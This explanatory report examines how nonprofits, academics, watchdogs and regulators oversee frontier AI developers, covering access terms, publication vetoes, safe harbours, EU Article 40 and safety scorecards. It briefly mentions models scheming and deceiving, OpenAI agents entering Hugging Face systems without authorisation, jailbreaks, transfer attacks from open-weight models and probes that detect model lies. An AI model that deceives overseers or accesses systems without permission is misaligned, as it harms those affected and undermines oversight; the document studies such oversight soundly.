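# Oversight of frontier AI by civil society and academia without enforcement authority

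## Who checks frontier AI developers and which powers they lack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. They also do most of the testing for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and they rely largely on their own results to decide whether a model is fit for release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

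Nonprofits, university researchers and advocacy groups do much of the outside checking that does happen. They have expertise and a public voice but no enforcement authority, which is the legal power to compel information, order or forbid an action, and penalise refusal. They learn about unreleased models and internal practice mostly from what a developer agrees to show them.

### The actors

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund METR, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them. Apollo Research studies scheming, which its chief executive,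 Hobbhahn (2026), describes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* as models knowingly deceiving people in pursuit of their own goals. SecureBio tests models for biological capabilities relevant to biosecurity and checks whether the safeguards against misuse hold. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or hour.

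University groups mostly build tests that anyone can run, but they cannot require companies to use them. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford (2024) combined five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on risks such as violence, fraud and deception, and tested 24 prominent models on them. They also reported that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them as of March 2024, and no mechanism ensured that major models were tested on any particular one.

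Watchdog and advocacy groups examine companies' conduct more than their models. They publish criticism, lobby legislators, complain to public officials and sometimes sue.

Governments have set up testing institutes, most prominently the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. It used to call itself a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and says it now focuses on the science of evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026). These institutes have public money and staff, but testing a model is different from governing its developer. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI describes its work with CAISI and UK AISI as testing partnerships and credits them with concrete improvements to its systems.

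Regulators hold legal powers. The European AI Office has powers specific to general-purpose AI, while state attorneys general in the United States can act under broader laws. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that watches OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured concessions from the company before they let it restructure.

### Testing, auditing and regulating

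People often use "test" and "audit" loosely, but their findings can prove different things. A test measures a model. For example, an evaluator might test whether the model can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure, and report a score. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. If a company has promised never to release a model above a certain score without a certain safeguard, an auditor checks whether the company ran the test properly, whether the safeguard exists and works, and who signed off. The auditor uses test results as evidence, along with records and interviews with staff.

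Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company because a model that never reaches the public can still do harm, for example if the company uses it internally or someone steals it. A good score on the public product is therefore weaker evidence of the company's safety than it seems.

Unlike a test or an audit, regulation sets a standard that the company did not choose and imposes consequences for failing it. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing does not replace regulation. An audit changes little if its standard is weak or if the company faces no consequences for failing.

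Most current practice is testing, and the developer usually sets the terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own evaluations, try different methods on the same question, or supply expertise or extra staff. It describes a role much like a consultant's, in which developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, and the outside work complements internal safety processes without replacing them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a harsher view from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. She says companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

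### Six powers

Six powers make it possible to compare bodies as different as a university laboratory and the European AI Office.

| Power | Private body without a contract | Private body with a contract | Regulator with full statutory powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To criticise in public | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality terms | Yes |
| To obtain access | Public products only | What the developer grants | Yes |
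| To publish without a veto | Yes, on what it can see | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, within secrecy laws |
| To compel information | No | No | Yes |
| To order a change or a halt | No, but it can ask a court | No, but it can ask a court | Yes |
| To penalise | No | No | Yes |

Outsiders who publicly criticize a developer risk only its goodwill, and their criticism can reach senior policymakers. On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn and METR's president both testified about incidents with AI agents before a US Senate subcommittee. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems. Evaluators can gather many of those facts only with access inside the developer, which requires a contract.

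OpenAI's newest contracts show how much access a developer can give outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme is based on embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's terms. For six weeks, its staff may study a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, read the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and review selected internal evaluations. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the individual staff members.

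Transluce itself says that this does not amount to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can request further conversations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. All of that may be true, but OpenAI still decides how much access assessors get.

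Outside testers negotiate publication rights separately. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced excerpts from the company's agreements with testers, which required them to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. This gave OpenAI a publication veto, a contractual right to stop a report from appearing. One excerpt also classed the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers about the veto.

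The 2026 terms are better. OpenAI now has the right to redact non-public information from a report. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to explain its own limits as essential to the deal. The largest remaining gap is in Transluce's agreement, which rules out publishing results on internal-only models, the ones the public knows least about. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

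An evaluator can also propose its own terms. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information in its reports but gives them no authority to conceal poor performance. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes separately from the company.

Bargaining can bind a developer only if it signs a contract, which it can later decline to renew. In principle, a developer could promise an evaluator to delay a release until the evaluator is satisfied, and to pay damages if it broke the promise. Transluce's list of terms includes no such promise. Transluce's disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

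Only law can supply the power to compel information, order a halt or impose penalties, and even a legislature has to choose to use it. Altman declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, which he was free to do because it was not a subpoena. A private group can go to court to seek an order that it has no power to issue itself. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed after OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation in July. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Only a judge could issue the injunction, and a group can sue only over conduct that existing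 law already forbids.

### Why a missing penalty matters

Economists have a simple model of when a company takes a precaution that it would rather skip. It goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment in the 1960s. Applied to a developer, it reads:

*C < p × (F + L)*

*C* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance that outsiders detect its absence, *F* is the legal penalty, and *L* is the loss of reputation and business once its absence becomes public. If the left side is smaller, the precaution is financially worthwhile.

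Two possible precautions are an extra round of tests, which costs $10 million, and holding back a major model for some months, which costs $100 million. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to show the expected loss from skipping a precaution under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Loss of reputation and business | Legal penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
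| No outside check | 5% | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluator, no fines | 30% | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Fines, no evaluator | 5% | 40 | 400 | 22 |
| Evaluator and fines | 30% | 60 | 400 | 138 |

If nobody checks the company, it skips both the extra tests and the delay. An evaluator makes detection more likely, and customers take its findings more seriously than a rumour, so the expected loss rises from 2 to 18. A loss of that size makes the extra tests worthwhile but is far too small to justify delaying the model.

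Better detection alone would not close the gap. Even if the evaluator caught every lapse, the expected loss would be only 60, the harm to reputation and business, because there is no legal penalty. Fines also work poorly if no one can find violations. Delay becomes the less costly choice only when detection is combined with a penalty.

The model also quantifies the effect of contract terms. If a publication veto keeps half of the evaluator's discoveries from the public, the effective chance of detection falls to 15 per cent and the expected loss to 9, so the company no longer has a reason to pay even for the extra tests.

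This model simplifies in at least two ways. First, the legal penalty is seldom exactly zero, because people who suffer damage may be able to sue. At the September hearing, Hawley asked why developers should not pay for what their systems break, and a firm liability rule would raise *F* without any new regulator. Second, evaluators can find faults that the developer did not know about and is glad to fix without being threatened. OpenAI says that outside reviewers' feedback changed how it estimated the worst that someone could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that CAISI and UK AISI found and developers repaired before release. These are real gains, but the developer chose to make the change in each case, so they are poor evidence of whether a company would make a fix it would rather not pay for.

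### What a checking body needs

Institutional capacity consists of staff, money, technical access, secure facilities and legal powers. Legal powers are of little use if a body cannot exercise them.

Staff may be the hardest resource for outside evaluators to get. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, so METR has to compete with those companies to hire them. The Frontier Model Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

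Funding for outside evaluators either comes with conditions or is too small. Philanthropy has filled the gap so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. The plan proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing.

Secure facilities matter because holding a developer's secrets makes an evaluator a target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by working on the developer's premises, as Transluce will, but they then depend on the developer for desks and devices.

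A public body needs all of this as well as its statute. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine inspection regimes in high-risk industries, from aircraft certification to medical software. It estimates, as a rough first approximation, that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might take hundreds of public employees, as nuclear safety does.

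### Three positions on what would be enough

Some argue that market pressure can keep frontier AI developers in check. Companies and governments that buy AI want evidence that it is safe, insurers want data before they write a policy, and a developer caught neglecting safety loses business. Brundage and colleagues lay out much of this reasoning, though they do not think market pressure is enough by itself. They argue that buyers need credible audits to tell careful developers from careless ones, which can otherwise make the same claims while spending less. Supporters can point out that OpenAI let in embedded evaluators when, as Mowshowitz observes, nobody was forcing it to. But OpenAI also decided how far the evaluators' access would fall short of "employee-like". Insurance can discipline developers only over risks that insurers are willing to cover, and some insurers exclude harm from AI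 altogether.

A middle camp wants private verifiers to check developers under public rules. It argues that governments will struggle to hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology, and that companies cannot credibly assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This overseer could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Related proposals would legally recognise independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems or developers. The worry is that auditors will be lenient to keep their clients. Stein and colleagues note that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they inspect. Brundage and colleagues would address this with disclosure of financial ties, standard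 contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry.

Others insist that only a public regulator is adequate. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen made this case to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked that government, not the companies, set mandatory and enforceable safety standards, because companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. It also demanded independent audits. The middle camp would use outside auditors too, but the two groups differ over how much of the standard-setting and policing to leave in private hands.

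Stein and colleagues propose dividing audits between public bodies and private firms according to how much is at stake. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could review governance and security and run tests that need only the model's outputs. The proposal follows practice in other industries. US aviation authorities are heavily involved at every stage, whereas for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence and the public body judges only the auditors. The study matched types of auditor to types of risk but did not measure which regimes prevented harm.

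## University researchers who test models without a right of access

A university group that wants to study a commercial model usually opens an account, like any other customer. It sends the model questions through the chat page or an API, which lets the group's own software send thousands of questions automatically, and records the answers. The developer has no veto over the resulting paper, but the terms of service the group accepted may forbid the research.

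Researchers without a right of access have found faults in AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites safeguards that failed in less common languages and a way to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own retraining service.

Researchers without a right of access see only the responses to their queries. They cannot inspect the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learns in training), its training data or its unedited internal reasoning. They often cannot tell whether the model itself or a separate filter refused a request. The developer may also change or withdraw the model during the study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast a customer can send questions may leave too few answers for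 a statistically sound result. Researchers without a contract can test only released products, so any danger they find has already reached the public.

### Bans and lawsuits

In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what a safety researcher does, such as writing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly, and without warning or explanation, suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no refunds, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

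Lawsuits are a more distant threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Security researchers have faced claims under the first law. The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give comes from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In trying to get the suit dismissed, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

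It is hard to know how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers picked milder topics or shared findings only with close contacts, but their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. In October 2024, Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers held an online workshop on outside evaluation with Humane Intelligence. According to Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said there that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that few were on record.

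### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits. Software companies already offered such promises to people who look for security holes. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI developers to extend them to research on every kind of flaw, including biased, abusive or dangerous output.

The legal commitment is a promise not to sue. The developer agrees to treat the research as authorised access and waives any term of service that would forbid it. Under the technical commitment, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hears appeals, and reinstates anyone it suspended by mistake. Researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

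How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic, which already had safe harbours for security work, reserved "final and sole discretion", which leaves a critic about as exposed as before. Under the proposal, researchers could justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Developers could also let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance. Each institution would hold its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

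A company's promises cannot protect researchers from criminal charges, and generating certain images is a crime in some places even for research. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for that work.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*. By the October workshop, attention had widened to what happens after someone finds a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he simply wrote a paper and posted it online, and that it was unclear whom to tell when other companies had built the flawed model into their products. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another large group, proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour, and shared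 infrastructure to send each report to every company affected.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the channels existed. They developed a system with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and incident databases. This makes flaws easier to report, but the developer still decides whether to fix them.

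### What developers adopted

OpenAI moved first, adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues named Cohere as the other partial exception in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the blog post that announced the letter. Cohere permitted stress tests and attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise.

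In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A developer that adopts it agrees not to take legal action and to support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. CyberScoop noted in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and can choose which of them get work. Anthropic asks researchers in its disclosure policy not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, but it supports their right to publish and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. The HackerOne statement covers only the adopting company's own systems, so it does not help a researcher whose test runs through someone else's model.

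In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found no sign of an appeals process at Anthropic. The company now publishes figures on bans and appeals. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the appeals. The figures do not separate researchers from other users, so readers cannot tell from them whether the company treats research fairly.

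Developers have been more willing to help outside researchers than to grant them a right of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that Anthropic gave safety researchers free API credit, typically $1,000, and supplied many mentors to a research training programme. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their leading models, so anyone could study them without needing an account that the developer could close. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) classed nine AI vendors as active supporters of outside vulnerability research, but only five of them had a dedicated channel for reporting AI flaws.

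All of this remains voluntary. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that Britain and the United States had addressed researcher access only in non-binding policy documents. Brundage and colleagues still argue for statutory safe harbours covering both lawsuits and account bans, and suggest that developers make binding promises in the meantime, including one not to retaliate. Even a perfect safe harbour would only protect researchers when they test the public product.

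### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines four levels of access, using terms that most of the later debate has adopted. Three levels cover access to the model, and the fourth covers access to the company's records.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
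| Black-box | Answers to chosen questions | That a fault exists, if a question exposes it |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, with a more efficient search for faults |
| White-box | The weights and every internal value, with freedom to retrain the model | Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability, and which parts of the model cause a fault |
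| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether the developer's methods were sound, and where a fault came from |

Black-box testing cannot show that a fault is absent, because nobody can try every possible question. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor checking whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently could compare many pairs of answers and find no difference, but an untried question might still reveal one. White-box access would let the auditor check whether the model's internal state represents the user's politics at all. If it does not, the auditor has much better evidence that the model will not pander in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for reading that internal state are imperfect.

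Researchers have got around limits on access by using the internals of a model with public weights to develop an attack, then trying it on a closed model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. It finds faults that closed and open models share, so researchers learn little from it about dangers specific to one developer's system.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) took a more favourable view of black-box access. Cen and Alur called it the minimum for an informative audit and stressed that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any type of model and lets auditors test the system as it behaves in practice. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum may still be too little for many purposes.

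Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as parts of access, along with depth, and note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A university group can spend a year on a released model, but it rarely sees the company's records. METR's evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic with employee-like access, are an exception among outsiders.

### How much access is enough

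People long argued about auditors' access to models without measuring how much each extra level of access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) published some measurements in November, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied three of an auditor's resources together: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power.

Their stand-in for the auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out one audit task. They gave the probe a fixed amount of each resource, trained it on examples with known answers, and scored it on new ones. After trying many combinations, they drew curves through those with equal scores, much as a map joins points of equal height. The paper has no theorem, but it does have a formal test for whether one resource can replace another. If *P(a, d, c)* is the best score a probe reached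 with access *a*, data *d* and computing power *c*, then access and data are interchangeable to the extent that

*P(more access, less data, c) = P(less access, more data, c)*

*P* is a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps for the probe to measure. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, an auditor needs little else to estimate it.

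In the second task, a dishonest developer secretly answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Each additional view inside the model helped, except that of the middle layer. The layer nearest the input was useful because it still carried traces of the input the model had actually received.

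The third task, detecting lies, used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The probe had to separate lies from honest replies. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that the probe always rates a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. The average results show how far data can stand in for access:

| Transcripts | No view of hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
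| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts but no access to hidden layers. The layer nearest the output helped most, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

All those lies came from models instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. The average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who trusted the first score would have badly overrated the probes. More data often made the probes transfer worse, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

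The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs, and the third used lies from a benchmark, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a frontier developer's systems. The pattern can still help researchers decide what access to request. A university group studying bias may gain more from a large query allowance than from access to the weights, and a developer can grant the queries with little risk to its secrets. A group that suspects the developer of tampering with the model's answers needs to see inside the model.

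### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about giving researchers access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, and a researcher who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to defeat its safeguards. Even modest access can leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out aspects of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Access can also threaten privacy. Carlini told the 2024 workshop about attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. A developer that promises not to ban researchers also has to distinguish them from criminals posing as researchers.

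The strongest replies to objections against auditor access address the risk that model weights will leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and employees may pose a greater risk than auditors because rival companies regularly recruit them.

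These methods still need work. Casper and colleagues say that designing an API that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem, and warn that some seemingly harmless combinations of internal values could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues say that the privacy-protecting tools must become more efficient and that setting up safeguards takes staff time. In response to concerns about impostors, Longpre and colleagues say that only people who obeyed the disclosure rules would be protected, so misuse would remain punishable, and that universities could screen applicants.

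Some of the resistance to direct access goes beyond security. When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it argued that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. The fairness results of Goyal and colleagues now lend it some support, but it fails badly on manipulation, where the probe limited to outputs revealed nothing. A blanket refusal of direct access is therefore as hard to defend as a demand for complete access. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which developers could object to specific requests and another party would rule on the objections.

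### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law already has such a process for large online platforms. Access to their data used to depend on the companies' goodwill, and they could easily withdraw it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free research access to its API in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the next year. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act legally requires platforms and search engines to provide access if they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population.

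A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for data needed to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and make their results freely available. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. Under a separate provision, researchers can ask the platform directly for data that is already public.

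The European Commission has enforced the right of access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, though evidence on the right's results is thin. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms can also comply narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that companies use the gap to offer anonymised, aggregated and predefined datasets. These are of little use to researchers who need to read individual posts. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the researcher Katrin Weller, in a keynote that September, called Article 40 helpful but imperfect.

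The Act reached a frontier developer in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. It chose that label because the Act has no category for AI platforms. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so researchers have had little chance to use them against OpenAI. (The EU's AI Act offers another route, through experts whom the European AI Office can appoint, but researchers cannot set it in motion themselves.)

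Article 40 could give researchers data that no safe harbour offers, such as how ChatGPT answers teenagers who mention self-harm. It is much less likely to give them access to the model itself. Lawmakers wrote the Act with feeds, shops and search results in mind, and Article 40 does not mention weights or hidden layers. If a researcher asked for them, OpenAI could object that they are not platform data or that they are trade secrets, and the coordinator in Ireland, where the company has its EU base, would have to decide.

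## Watchdog groups and the attorneys general they appeal to

The United States has no counterpart to Article 40 that applies to AI developers, so American watchdog groups rely on published documents, leaks and whatever companies choose to tell them. Some use this material to grade companies publicly, hoping that a bad grade will embarrass them. Others take it to a state attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer and charity laws and can demand documents and sue.

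### Public scorecards

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (which covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and information sharing. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies, and five replied.

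Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
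|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Every domain counts equally, so a company can offset weak safety plans with good disclosure. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing makes up for much of its D+ for existential safety, although existential safety matters far more if the institute is right about the dangers.

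The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its index is a review of company disclosures rather than an audit. The institute also cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them.

The graders also take sides on policy. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the seven panellists founded Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that has clashed publicly with OpenAI. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much any one panellist affected a result.

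SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that developers publish, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. In July 2025, a year before SaferAI's latest update, its highest rating was 35 per cent, for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33. These ratings measure the quality of written commitments, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

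The Future of Life Institute's scorecard uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, though the institute's own panel assigns the grades. Agreement between the two scorecards on that domain is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Whether a grade changes conduct

Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States explain the five companies' fuller safety frameworks at least as well as the index does. Meta is the best evidence that grades influence companies, since it rose from sixth place to fourth and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks in the same period, and xAI's grade fell even though it did so.

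Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, and some said a pause would depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. These companies hold the four highest grades. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not for this one, and received an F.

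Grades may still have effects that don't show up in a company's announcements, since they might influence a buyer, a job applicant or a legislator. The institute makes specific recommendations, such as asking OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and keeps its indicators largely the same between editions. A researcher could therefore check whether companies fix the faults it names more often than comparable faults it leaves out. Without such a comparison, there is no good evidence that a grade has changed what a frontier developer does.

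### The petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled and which had a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 the company proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have received shares in it but given up control.

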